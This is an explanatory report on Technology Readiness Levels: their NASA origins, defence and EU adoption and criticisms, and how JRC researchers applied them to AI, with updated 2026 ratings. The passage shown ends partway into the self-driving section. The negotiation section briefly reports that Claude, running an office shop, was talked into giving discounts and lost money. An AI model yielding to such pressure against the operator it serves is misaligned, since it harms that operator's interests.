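# Technology Readiness Levels and their use in assessing the maturity of AI

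## What is a Technology Readiness Level, and how is one assigned?

Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale that rates a technology's maturity by the conditions under which it has worked. The scale runs from TRL 1, where researchers have observed and reported the basic principles, to TRL 9, where the finished system has worked in real use. NASA devised it so that specialists in rockets, electronics and life support could report progress in the same terms, and managers could decide whether a technology was ready for a mission. The US Department of Defense, the European Union and many private companies now use it too.

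NASA's guidebook for assessors defines a Technology Readiness Level by the "performance history" of a system, subsystem or component, so the level describes what the technology has done so far. It doesn't measure the technology's cost, the demand for it, or how long the remaining work will take. Much of the trouble people have had with the scale comes from assuming that it does.

### From seven levels to nine

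During the Apollo programme, NASA held a flight readiness review before each launch. In 1969, planners considering future space stations suggested a similar review of technology, to check whether a proposed vehicle could be built at all. Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the scale to that suggestion. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, turned the idea into a scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, the highest of which was validation of the system in space. Sadin and two colleagues formally defined the levels in a 1989 paper.

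NASA had added levels 8 and 9 to the scale by 1991 at the latest. Its *Integrated Technology Plan for the Civil Space Program* (1991) lists all nine levels, in almost the same words that John Mankins, a NASA technology manager, used in a 1995 white paper. A NASA director also showed the nine levels at a workshop in March 1992 (Reck, *NASA Space Research & Technology Overview (ITP)*, 1992). The National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) credits levels 8 and 9 to Mankins's white paper, which dates them too late.

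Mankins dates the change to the late 1980s. In an interview for Lab to Market Leadership's *From NASA to Startups*, he recalled that flight planners at two NASA centres had begun discussing their own readiness scale for the later stages of development. He extended the existing scale to cover those stages so that the whole agency would use the same terms, and called this "a defensive measure". The 1995 paper instead contributed a discussion of each level, about a paragraph long, with examples and a note on cost.

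### What each level requires

The table below pairs the nine levels with the evidence an assessor should ask for. The definitions follow *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), but replace its references to space with general terms. The evidence comes from a later NASA table, reprinted in the National Academies Press' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*. A breadboard is a rough working assembly of parts on a bench. A relevant environment means test conditions close to those of real use, or a simulation of them. An operational environment means the real conditions of use.

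| Environment | TRL | Definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (TRL 1 and 2 largely on paper) | 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research |
| | 2 | Concept or application formulated | Written description of the application, its feasibility and its benefit |
| | 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis and experiments that confirm predictions of key parameters |
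| | 4 | Component or breadboard validated in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions; a written definition of the relevant environment |
| Relevant | 5 | Component or breadboard validated in a relevant environment | Test results from that environment; a written statement of what scaling up will require |
| | 6 | System model or prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Test results from a high-fidelity prototype that addresses all critical scaling issues |
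| Operational | 7 | System prototype demonstrated in the operational environment | Test results from a prototype on the real platform, in real conditions |
| | 8 | Actual system completed and qualified | Test results for the final product in its final configuration |
| | 9 | Actual system proven in operation | Records of successful missions |

NASA accepts ground tests at TRL 8, so the operational label there refers to the conditions for which the product must qualify.

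The definitions of TRL 4 and TRL 5 differ only in one phrase, "laboratory environment" for TRL 4 and "relevant environment" for TRL 5, but the examples in Mankins's paper show how much this changes the test. Its TRL 4 example is a new control method for aircraft electronics. Engineers run the algorithm partly on a computer and partly on bench-top hardware such as gyroscopes, and feed it simulated vehicle inputs. Its TRL 5 example is a new solar-cell material. Engineers build it into an actual solar array, connect the array to power supplies and a supporting structure, and test the assembly in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight. Both tests happen indoors, but the TRL 5 test connects the part to realistic components and exposes it to the heat, vacuum and light that could make it fail.

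A test in space can count as either TRL 6 or TRL 7. A TRL 7 prototype must be at or near full size and belong to the planned application, whereas a TRL 6 model can be smaller and serve an application that is only similar. Mankins's example for TRL 6 is a radiator that sheds heat through liquid droplets, flown as a small working model on the Space Shuttle or a space station. It has to fly because no ground facility combines the weightlessness, vacuum and temperature that together determine whether it works. His example for TRL 7 is the Mars Pathfinder rover, a prototype for later small rovers of the same design. Mankins adds that TRL 7 is mostly meant to give managers confidence, and that many technologies skip it.

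### How an assessment works

Assessors first divide the planned system into parts and pick out those that are both essential and new. For each part, they record the intended use and environment, collect the test records, and compare these with the criteria for each level. The technology receives the highest level whose criteria it meets. Héder notes that NASA, the Department of Defense and private firms came to give this job to people outside the development team. Large programmes repeat the process. AcqNotes' *Technology Readiness Level*, a guide to US defence purchasing, describes an assessment as a compilation of lower-level assessments that can span several years.

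A TRL applies to one design in one use. In Mankins's example, a new engine for an existing launch vehicle does not inherit the vehicle's TRL 9, but starts at whatever level its own tests support. The level at which a technology is safe to adopt also varies by technology. In Sadin's 1989 paper, as Héder reports it, electronic circuits could be used on a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, but propulsion systems had to reach level 6 and preferably 7.

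TRLs form an ordinal scale, so the steps have an order but no fixed size, and the numbers are unsuited to arithmetic. According to Mankins's notes on cost, TRL 4 probably costs several times as much to reach as TRL 3, and TRL 5 is likely to cost several times as much again. TRL 8 is typically the most expensive, and TRL 9 costs less. A chief scientist at Boeing, whom Héder cites, found that most of the company's projects reached TRL 6 before they had committed even 10% of their total funds. Measured by spending, a project at TRL 6 is therefore usually far from two-thirds finished.

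Assessors rate a whole system by the minimum rule, which gives the system the TRL of its least ready essential part. A system with three essential parts at TRL 9, 8 and 4 is therefore at TRL 4. Averaging the levels would give (9 + 8 + 4) / 3 = 7, which would imply that a prototype had worked in real conditions, even though one part has never been tested outside the laboratory.

The average fails for a mathematical reason as well. A second system whose three parts are all at TRL 6 has a lower average than the first system, 6 against 7. But the labels on an ordinal scale are arbitrary as long as they keep their order, so we could add ten to every label from 5 upward. The first system's parts would then be at 19, 18 and 4, averaging about 13.7, while the second system would average 16 and rank higher, even though neither system had changed. The minimum ranks the second system higher under both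 labellings because it depends only on order.

The rule covers only essential parts, so a programme can raise its level by replacing an immature part with an older one that works. The rule also sets only an upper limit on the system's level. If three parts are each at TRL 9 but nobody has ever connected them, the system they would form is not yet at TRL 9.

### Why the Department of Defense adopted it

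In the late 1990s the Department of Defense planned to raise its annual spending on new weapons to about $60 billion, 40% above the 1997 level. Its programmes had a long record of overruns. A Senate subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, what the department could learn from private industry. Mankins remembers briefing 60 or 70 GAO auditors on TRLs around 1997.

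GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) examined 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from companies known for developing advanced products quickly. GAO asked the managers of each technology what its TRL was when it entered product development, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9. GAO then compared these TRLs with the cost and schedule records of the four products that had been in development long enough to have such records.

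| Product | TRLs of key technologies at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

The pattern is striking, but the study's design is weak. Managers gave the ratings in hindsight, when they knew how their projects had gone. Both products that overran were Army programmes, and both that kept to plan came from firms GAO had chosen for their success, so we cannot tell from the table whether the overruns came from immature technology or from other differences between the Army and firms such as Ford. GAO also noted that changes in scope, funding and pace had added to the Comanche's problems.

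A comparison within the Comanche programme is more persuasive because the customer and budget were the same. The rotor and engine entered at TRL 5 and caused few problems. The integrated avionics and the infrared sensor entered at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had got past TRL 5. The delays were concentrated in the least mature parts, as one would expect from the minimum rule.

GAO recommended that the department assess technology with TRLs or something like them, and that it wait for roughly TRL 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon. The leading companies translated their own standards into TRLs, and most of them waited for TRL 8. Héder describes the recommendation as a ban on anything below level 7 "in any circumstances", which is stronger than what GAO wrote. GAO allowed for a lower level when the schedule was generous, and for a higher one when the whole product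 depended on a single technology.

The department generally agreed with the report and endorsed TRLs for major new programmes in 2001. A handbook for assessors followed in 2003. The scale still governs the decision at Milestone B, the point in the purchasing process when full engineering development begins. According to AcqNotes, a programme sets out how it will mature its critical technologies before Milestone B, and any that still fall short need a plan for catching up afterwards.

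### How the European Union adopted it

The European Space Agency adopted the scale in the mid-2000s, and from there it spread to fields far from space. In 2011 an expert group of industrialists advised the European Commission on the "valley of death", their name for the problem that Europe produced plenty of good research but turned too little of it into products. The group described the problem in TRLs and recommended the scale for all EU research funding. Héder points out that many of the industries involved already used TRLs because space agencies and armed forces required their suppliers to use them.

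Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014, put the advice into practice. Its definitions replaced "space environment" with "operational environment" and "component and/or breadboard" with "technology". Officials used the levels mainly to set where funded projects should start and end. For instance, projects under a call on paper-based electronics were expected to start at TRL 3 and aim for TRL 5. The health chapter did not use TRLs.

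The successor programme, Horizon Europe, still uses the scale in 2026 and often makes a TRL range a condition of funding. Its European Innovation Council runs separate schemes for early, middle and late levels. According to EURAXESS, the European Commission's site for researchers, the scale is the current point of reference for EU projects, and applicants declare their own level.

One of Héder's objections to the European version is that the expert group never said what rate of failure it would accept, and without such a figure nobody can tell a valley of death from ordinary selection. If 5% of projects fail at each of the eight steps, 66% of ideas at TRL 1 will reach TRL 9, and if 20% fail at each step, 17% will. In its 1991 plan, NASA treated such losses as normal and aimed to replace 15–20% of its base research every year.

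### Criticisms and replies

Assessors disagree about how to interpret and apply the levels. *NASA Technology Readiness Level Assessment Using a Model Based Systems Engineering Framework*, from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, reports that contractors often apply the NASA process inconsistently. ESA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)* acknowledges that agencies and companies define or interpret the levels differently. Interpretations differed early on. To explain the scale, GAO described an imaginary aircraft radio that reaches TRL 6 when a generic model works "in a laboratory environment". Under Mankins's definitions, published four years earlier, a laboratory test earns TRL 4, unless the laboratory reproduces the conditions of flight.

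Defenders of the scale respond by pointing to written criteria and outside assessors. In the Lab to Market Leadership interview, Mankins calls the scale a "contact sport", meaning that developers and users have to argue over a rating to settle it. This is a fair reply when that argument takes place, but it does little for funding applications in which applicants rate their own technology.

Critics also object that the scale neglects how well parts work together. The Comanche's avionics contractor struggled to make the separate modules work simultaneously within the limits on size and weight, and assessors miss that sort of failure when they rate one module at a time. The upper levels cover it in principle, since tests from TRL 6 onward are of a system or subsystem, but engineers have added separate integration readiness levels to rate the connections between parts.

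A TRL also doesn't measure how hard it will be to reach the next level. Two technologies can both be at TRL 4 when one needs only a larger test rig and the other needs a material that nobody has yet made. Mankins acknowledges this and proposes two companion measures, a degree-of-difficulty rating for reaching the next level and a rating of how much the technology matters to the organisation. NASA used them alongside TRLs to manage an exploration portfolio worth more than $800 million, but most TRLs are quoted without them.

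The scale's loss of precision outside aerospace is harder to repair. EARTO, Europe's association of research and technology organisations, objected in its 2014 paper *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool* that the nine levels, which run in a straight line, leave out the feedback by which later stages of innovation send people back to earlier ones. Reaching TRL 9 also doesn't show that a technology will sell. Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at TRL 8 because it cost too much. Héder proposes a version of the scale for each field, with its own examples and tests. A 2013 international standard provides one for space, with three examples per level. EURAXESS points to one for drug development that places preclinical studies at TRL 1 to 4 and the application to begin human trials at TRL 5. Héder found in 2017 that the Commission had introduced the scale in most other fields without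 such a guide.

Tailoring cannot fix everything, because the scale assumes that a technology's environment stays the same. This is true of space, where the scale was first used, so a part that worked there last year should work there next year. In computing, the environment changes. Héder's example is SHA-1, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, which was once widely used and trusted. By 2015 rented computing power had become so cheap that an attacker could produce two files with the same fingerprint for around $100,000. SHA-1 had become obsolete even though nobody had altered it. The scale has no level for a technology that used to be at TRL 9. Héder concludes that for information technology a TRL alone is close to meaningless, and that a usable rating must also name the environment and the date.

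## How did Martínez-Plumed and colleagues apply the scale to AI?

Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, argued that a TRL for artificial intelligence must specify how much the technology has to handle, as well as the environment and date that Héder asked for. They wrote for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and intended their method for researchers applying for funding and the officials who assess their applications.

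By 2020 Google's translator was a finished product that gave people the gist of a text without human help, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put that kind of translation at TRL 9. They put fully automatic, high-quality translation at TRL 1 to 3 for restricted subjects and at TRL 1 for unrestricted ones. Machine translation therefore had no single TRL, and anyone who quoted one was making unstated assumptions about how good the translation had to be and which texts it had to cover.

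*Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), an article in the journal *Telematics and Informatics*, presents the same method and uses it to forecast how AI will develop.

### How the authors built the charts

AI is a research field with many products, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues first divided it into seven categories. They chose one or two technologies from each, relying mostly on their own knowledge of the field. They then added virtual assistants such as Siri as a twelfth technology, because these combine several categories.

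Martínez-Plumed and colleagues defined three to six generality levels for each technology. In principle, each level covers all the tasks and conditions of the previous level and more. A system can become more general by doing more kinds of task or by coping with worse conditions, such as noise or poor light, and the levels combine both in one ordered list. In speech recognition, the first level is a fixed set of voice commands, the second is large-vocabulary dictation in a limited domain, and the third is free speech, with noise and accents, in a limited context. The last is recognising speech anywhere as well as a native speaker does.

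The nesting guards against a technology looking mature when no single system can do much. That could happen if assessors rated separate niches instead, because developers could fill the field with narrow products, each at TRL 9.

For machine translation and self-driving cars, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used existing scales, which mostly grade systems by how little human help they need. A system can need less help without being more general. A car that drives itself only in dry weather needs less help than a car with cruise control, but it works on fewer roads and in fewer seasons. The authors acknowledged this mismatch for translation but kept the existing scale.

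They rated each generality level on the standard nine TRLs, using a checklist adapted from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that includes several criteria suited to software. Experiments on synthetic data count towards TRL 2, experiments on small representative data sets towards TRL 3, and experiments on full-scale problems towards TRL 4. TRL 8 requires thoroughly debugged software, along with certificates and licences from regulators.

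Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave each generality level the highest TRL that any company or research team had reached by 2020. They used the best performer rather than the average because competitors copy digital technology quickly, as researchers publish their papers and code and staff move between firms. That assumption is fair for an algorithm but weaker for a robot or a fleet of cars, because hardware can't be downloaded.

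Readiness-vs-generality charts plot the results, with generality on the horizontal axis and the TRL on the vertical. The table below lists the ratings behind all twelve charts. The ratings come from the main text of the 2020 report, except the fifth rating for self-driving cars, which appears only in a caption.

| Category | Technology | TRL at each generality level, narrowest first |
|---|---|---|
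| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Expert systems (programs that reason from stored knowledge) | 9, 5–9, 1 |
| Learning | Recommender systems | 9, 9, 2–6, 2–4 |
| | Apprentices by demonstration (programs that learn a task from examples of someone doing it) | 9, 9, 2 |
| Communication | Machine translation | 9, 9, 9, 1–3, 1 |
| | Speech recognition | 9, 9, 3–7, 1–3 |
| Perception | Facial recognition | 9, 7–9, 1–3 |
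| | Text recognition | 9, 9, 5–9, 2–6 |
| Planning | Transport scheduling | 9, 9, 3–7 |
| Physical interaction | Self-driving cars | 9, 9, 9, 8, 5–7, 1–3 |
| | Home-cleaning robots | 9, 3, 1 |
| Social and collaborative intelligence | Negotiation agents (programs that trade or bargain) | 9, 3–5, 1–3 |
| Several categories | Virtual assistants | 9, 7–9, 1–3 |

Every technology is at TRL 9 at its narrowest level, and none is above TRL 7 at its broadest.

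### A worked example: home-cleaning robots

At the first generality level, a robot does one cleaning task and doesn't have to handle unfamiliar objects. Robot vacuum cleaners, window cleaners and pool cleaners fit this description. Their makers can design the whole machine around the task. Many homes already had a robot vacuum cleaner in 2020, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put this level at TRL 9.

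At the second level, the robot still does one job, but the job involves varied household objects. It might have to lift ornaments and put them back, or fold laundry. No two piles of clothes are alike, so the robot needs much better perception and dexterity. Researchers had built prototypes that folded laundry or ironed clothes, but bed-making and most bathroom cleaning had not quite reached the prototype stage. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues based their rating on the most advanced of these tasks and assigned the level TRL 3, experimental proof of concept.

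A robot at the third level does many different chores, probably with limbs of some kind. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found no evidence for anything above TRL 1 at this level.

The chart therefore has three points, at TRL 9, 3 and 1, and the largest drop comes where the robot has to start handling objects. According to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, companies such as iRobot, Amazon, Samsung and Xiaomi were competing at the first level by adding features like video calls and voice assistants, rather than concentrating on that gap. The researchers expect a general cleaner to affect millions of jobs, whereas the robot vacuum cleaner reached TRL 9 without transforming society.

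The example also exposes a flaw in the method. A laundry-folding robot belongs to the second level but cannot vacuum a floor, so the second level, as rated, doesn't include the first. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated the level by its best task as well as its best performer, which is the opposite of NASA's rule of taking the minimum. If they had required success at every task in the level, bed-making would have set a lower rating.

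### The panel and the error bars

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then showed their draft ratings to a panel of 16 named experts, each a specialist in at least one of the technologies or areas. The experts applied the same checklist, suggested further evidence and pointed out disagreements. Where doubt remained, the researchers drew a vertical error bar, which the table above shows as a range.

Fourteen of the 16 experts worked at the two institutions that also employed the three authors, ten at the Universitat Politècnica de València and four at the European Commission, so the panel was less independent than they say. The authors accept that a larger panel with more training in TRLs would give firmer ratings, especially if it used a formal procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

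The error bars combine doubt about the evidence with differences between products. Expert systems at the second level, for example, range from TRL 5 to 9, partly because they included both prototypes and commercial products. Under the best-performer rule, one commercial product in regular use should be enough for TRL 9. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also doubted whether the commercial systems, including IBM's Watson, worked with as little human upkeep as the second level requires. This doubt justifies an error bar, but readers can't tell how much of the range it explains.

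### Forecasting from the charts

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the shape of a curve to judge how readily a technology will progress. A steep drop between two generality levels suggests that researchers still lack some fundamental idea, so progress will probably be slow. They argue that raising a test score from 70% to 80% is usually a matter of time, but that getting from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes more than incremental work. A flat curve suggests that the fundamental ideas already exist and that progress could be smoother.

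They also offer two less hopeful interpretations of flat curves. A flat curve at a middling TRL may mean that the remaining obstacles are safety, usability or public expectations. And if no part of the curve reaches TRL 9, nobody is selling the technology, so there is no industry to pay for more research. Sales of robot vacuum cleaners, by contrast, created companies that could invest in the next step. Self-driving cars are an exception, because wealthy carmakers were funding them before there was a product to sell.

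Martínez-Plumed and colleagues drew curves for virtual assistants in 2000, 2010 and 2020, which show change over time directly. At the first generality level, an assistant answers set written questions on one subject. At the second, it answers spoken questions on many subjects. At the third, it holds open-ended conversations, learns the user's routines and anticipates requests.

The second level moved furthest. Around 2000 it was at TRL 1 to 3, and most of the research was on recognising speech. Over the next decade it rose to TRL 3 to 7, as Google launched a voice search and IBM built prototypes of Watson to compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but no virtual assistant was on the market yet. Apple released Siri in 2011, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had released their own assistants by 2014, and by 2020 the second level was at TRL 7 to 9. The third level was still at TRL 1 to 3, so the steep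 part of the curve had moved one level to the right.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider whole curves more robust than the history of a single point, and much better than a history that ignores generality. Someone who tracked only smartphone ownership would have seen progress stop once nearly everyone had a phone, even though people went on using their phones for new tasks.

The history of virtual assistants fits the rule about steep drops, but it is a weak test of the rule. It covers only one technology, and the authors drew the two earlier curves in hindsight. The rule also doesn't specify how long a level takes to mature, so the history would have fitted equally well whether the second level had taken five years or fifty.

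Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that "we are still terribly bad at predicting" which products will arrive, even in the short term. They also accept that a finished product can fail, as Microsoft's animated office helper, Clippy, did when it put people off assistants.

### What does a slope show?

Both axes of these charts are ordinal, so the steepness of a curve has no fixed meaning. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede in a footnote that a grid would be more accurate than a plot and that the lines between the points have no real meaning.

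For example, an assessor could add a level to the home-cleaning chart between the first and the second, for robots that vacuum and also pick up one familiar kind of object, such as socks. If a prototype of this robot were at TRL 6, the ratings would be 9, 6, 3 and 1, and the steep drop would disappear even though no robot had improved.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recognise that splitting a level can flatten the curve, and they recommend it as a way to turn one impossible step into several feasible research projects. Splitting levels is useful for planning research, but it undermines the forecasts, because the same technology can look promising or stuck depending on who defines the levels.

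Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' sorting of the charts into steep and flatter curves is hard to reproduce, and they never specify how large a drop counts as steep. They list facial recognition among the flatter, more promising curves and negotiation agents among the steep ones, but both drop by at least four levels. Facial recognition falls from TRL 7–9 to TRL 1–3 in a single step, and negotiation agents fall from TRL 9 to TRL 3–5. Text recognition is also on the steep list, although its ratings decline gradually and they later name it among the technologies that combine high readiness with high generality.

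In the second edition of the JRC report, *AI Watch* (2022), Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues redrew the generality levels for facial recognition, replacing three with five. The ratings changed from 9, 7–9 and 1–3 to 9, 9, 5–9, 3–5 and 1–4, so they fell much more gradually as generality increased. Better software may explain part of this change, but the two charts don't show how much, because the levels changed too. The top level in 2020 had required both recognition in poor conditions and robustness to race and sex. The second edition split these into separate levels and added a new top level for people in face masks, which the pandemic had made common.

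The order of the levels is still informative, regardless of how they are spaced. For example, a funder can see from the home-cleaning chart that the obstacle is handling varied objects.

### Inconsistent ratings and the problem of regulation

Some ratings in the 2020 report differ between a chart's caption and the text beside it. For text recognition, the text puts the second, third and fourth levels at TRL 9, 5–9 and 2–6, while the caption puts them at 5–9, 2–6 and "very low". The caption's ratings look like the text's shifted by one level. For cars that drive themselves in some conditions while the driver stays ready to take over, the caption gives TRL 5–7 and the text gives TRL 8.

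The boundary between TRL 6 and TRL 7 is also loose. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues assign TRL 7 to early expert systems such as MYCIN because they had prototypes in a relevant environment, but their definition of TRL 7 requires an operational environment. This mistake is easy to make because a simulated operational environment is acceptable at both levels of the checklist.

Regulation causes a more serious inconsistency. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues exclude regulatory delays, cost and public acceptance from their ratings, but their definition of TRL 8 requires certification by regulators. Their TRL 8 rating for partly self-driving cars is therefore puzzling, because they report in the same passage that regulatory and legal complications, among other problems, had kept those cars from going on sale.

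Legal approval also affects the TRL of facial recognition. The second generality level in 2020 covers places such as railway stations and airports, where the operator controls the camera and the lighting but not the person. Developers were testing systems in such places, which is enough for TRL 7. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that TRL 8 needs approval, and some authorities had banned the systems. The Shanghai metro was already using one, which they count as TRL 9. Similar software therefore had different TRLs in different countries for legal reasons. A reader who sees only the range of 7 to 9 can't tell whether the software makes too many mistakes or a government has forbidden it. Assessors could avoid this confusion by reporting legal approval separately.

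### The proposal to use benchmarks

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest supporting expert judgement with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks correspond roughly to TRLs. Atari video games are simulated environments, so success at them could be evidence for TRL 5 or 6. Tests for self-driving cars could support TRL 7. Some competitions on Kaggle, a website where people build models for real data sets, could support TRL 8, because the organisers could use the winning model immediately.

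This mapping conflicts with one of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' own ratings. They rated learning from many demonstrations at TRL 9, largely because programs could learn to play video games that way, but under the mapping, success at such games would be rated TRL 5 or 6.

Assessors would also have to decide what score is high enough. Suppose a facial recognition system identifies 700 of 1,000 test photographs. If the 300 errors are spread evenly across all kinds of photograph, the system is unreliable everywhere. If they are all on blurred photographs, the system works very well at a narrow level of generality that excludes such photographs, but not at a broader level that includes them. Because the score is 70% in both cases, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would ask for a much higher one, such as 99%. Even then, a system could pass while failing on every photograph of some small group,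 if that group made up less than 1% of the test. Scoring each group separately would be safer.

Many benchmarks also have several measures, and improving one can worsen another. Developers can tune a system to the benchmark instead of the real problem, in which case it would never advance from TRL 7 to TRL 9. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues left the full mapping for later work.

The second edition applies the idea to facial recognition. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count near-perfect scores on public benchmarks as TRL 5. They count a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as TRL 7, because it imposes time limits and uses photographs of more than 8 million people. But they count NIST's test of accuracy across demographic groups as TRL 5, and its test with artificial masks added to border-crossing photographs as TRL 4. Someone still has to judge how realistic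 each test is, so benchmarks only partly replace expert opinion.

### The warning about funding calls

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that the TRL targets in EU funding calls push researchers towards narrow solutions. A team that must reach a high TRL by the end of its project can simplify the problem, choose one domain where its techniques happen to work, and make adjustments specific to it. The resulting system will meet the target but may not work anywhere else. The authors are most concerned about programmes for early-stage research, such as the EU's Future and Emerging Technologies scheme.

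They give no figures on how often this happens, but their charts show the incentive, since moving left along the curve is usually easier than raising it. They propose that applicants state how they expect a narrow result to generalise, so that evaluators can take this into account.

Publicity creates a similar incentive. DeepMind's AlphaGo program became famous for beating a human master at the board game Go. Later versions, which learned several board games without human examples, attracted less attention even though they were more general.

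Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn that a project promising "artificial general intelligence" or "human-level machine intelligence" may be too vague to evaluate. A technology cannot have a TRL without defined tasks and conditions.

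## How well did the ratings anticipate what AI did next?

By late 2026, AI had advanced far beyond the JRC's ratings for broad language abilities. The low ratings for negotiation and for cars that can drive anywhere have proved more accurate.

The second edition came out in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added logistics robots, inspection and maintenance robots, systems that generate images and sound, and what they called massive multi-modal models. These are large neural networks, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, that learn from huge collections of text, and sometimes images, and can do many different tasks. The researchers left at least eight of the original twelve sets of ratings unchanged, and in their method chapter they still defined the best performer "as per 2020". An unchanged rating is therefore weak evidence that anyone had reassessed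 the technology.

### The ratings in late 2026

The 2026 ratings below are this report's own, and no expert panel has reviewed them. They are based on the best performer and use the JRC's published generality levels and TRL checklist. Where a rating is a range, the lower number covers the whole scope named in the generality level and the higher number covers its main uses.

| Technology at its generality level | 2020 | 2022 | Late 2026 | Main reason |
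|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning any task from a few demonstrations | 2 | 2 | 7–9 | Agents complete many real freelance projects but fail more than half |
| High-quality translation in any domain | 1 | 1 | 7–9 | In general use, but tested in only some domains and languages |
| Expert systems with broad knowledge and common sense | 1 | 1 | 7–9 | In general use, but poor at recognising their own errors |
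| Open-ended virtual assistants | 1–3 | 1–3 | 7–9 | Conversation is a mature product; anticipating needs is newer |
| Negotiation among varied agents | 1–3 | 1–3 | 5–7 | Simulations and small trials, with serious failures |
| Self-driving, automation level 4 | 5–7 | 4–7 | 9 | Public driverless taxis within set limits |
| Self-driving, automation level 5 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 4–6 | No car copes alone with everything a typical driver handles |
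| Multi-modal models: tasks and inputs beyond language | – | 3–5 | 7–9 | Images, audio and video in consumer products; robots lag |
| Multi-modal models: reasoning and common sense | – | 1–3 | 7–9 | Major mathematical proofs; social reasoning is less well tested |

Six rows share the range 7–9 because the same general-purpose models supply most of the evidence for all of them.

### Language and reasoning

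Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reserved the top level of learning by demonstration for one system that could watch a few examples of a task in a workplace, such as a sales office or a newspaper's editorial office, and then automate it. They expected no breakthrough in the near term. They thought the problem might depend on symbolic representations of knowledge, which researchers had already explored for decades.

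Language models have since achieved much of this by a different method. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The index is an imperfect match for the rating because it doesn't test whether an agent can learn by watching someone work. The newest model also still fails most of the projects, so it is not at TRL 9 for "any task".

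The TRL 2 rating was probably too low even in 2022. In the same edition, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe language models that could carry out a task after seeing very few examples, and they credit GPT-3 with writing essays, summaries, translations and computer code. By their own checklist, this was evidence for TRL 3. They seem to have treated language models as a separate technology and not applied this evidence to the rating.

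The assessment called high-quality translation in any domain a "utopia" in the short or mid term, mainly because literary translators have to handle metaphor, humour and the differences between near-synonyms. By 2025, the organisers of the field's main annual competition found their usual test texts too easy. Kocmi and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, deliberately selected difficult texts from four or five domains and had professionals mark the errors. Many of the systems they tested were general-purpose language models rather than dedicated translation systems. The test did not cover every domain, which is the reason for the lower end of the range.

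Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown anything resembling common sense, even in research. They also required a system at this level to reason about what it does not know. Progress on that is harder to judge, and nobody can yet say with much precision how close AI is. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

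The researchers came closest to anticipating what happened with virtual assistants. They rated the top level at TRL 1 to 3, but their chapter on trends says it "may be changing rapidly to higher TRLs", because companies were investing heavily and simpler assistants were already widespread. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. The top level also requires anticipating requests, which came later. OpenAI began selling a version of this in September 2025 with Pulse, which prepares daily updates from a user's conversations and calendar.

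The reasoning rating went out of date fastest. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that language models tended to predict the next small step rather than form high-level plans, and cited early attempts at proving theorems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). The level also covers physical intuition, cause and effect, and understanding other minds, so a proof demonstrates only part of what it requires. On the perceptual side, Google's Gemini app, which accepts images, audio and video, has passed a billion monthly users (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, October 2026).

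Negotiation has moved much less. The top level involves agents with different goals, some of them erratic or malicious, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected high TRLs to take a long time. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where AI agents bought from other AI agents. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a seller's speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as its quality. In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Staff talked Claude into giving discounts, and the shop lost money.

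### Cars and household robots

A car at automation level 4 drives itself without needing anyone ready to take over, but only under conditions its developer specifies, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Level 5 removes those limits. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered level 5 ill-defined, since it differs from level 4 only in the range of conditions, and took it to mean driving in roughly the conditions a typical driver can handle.

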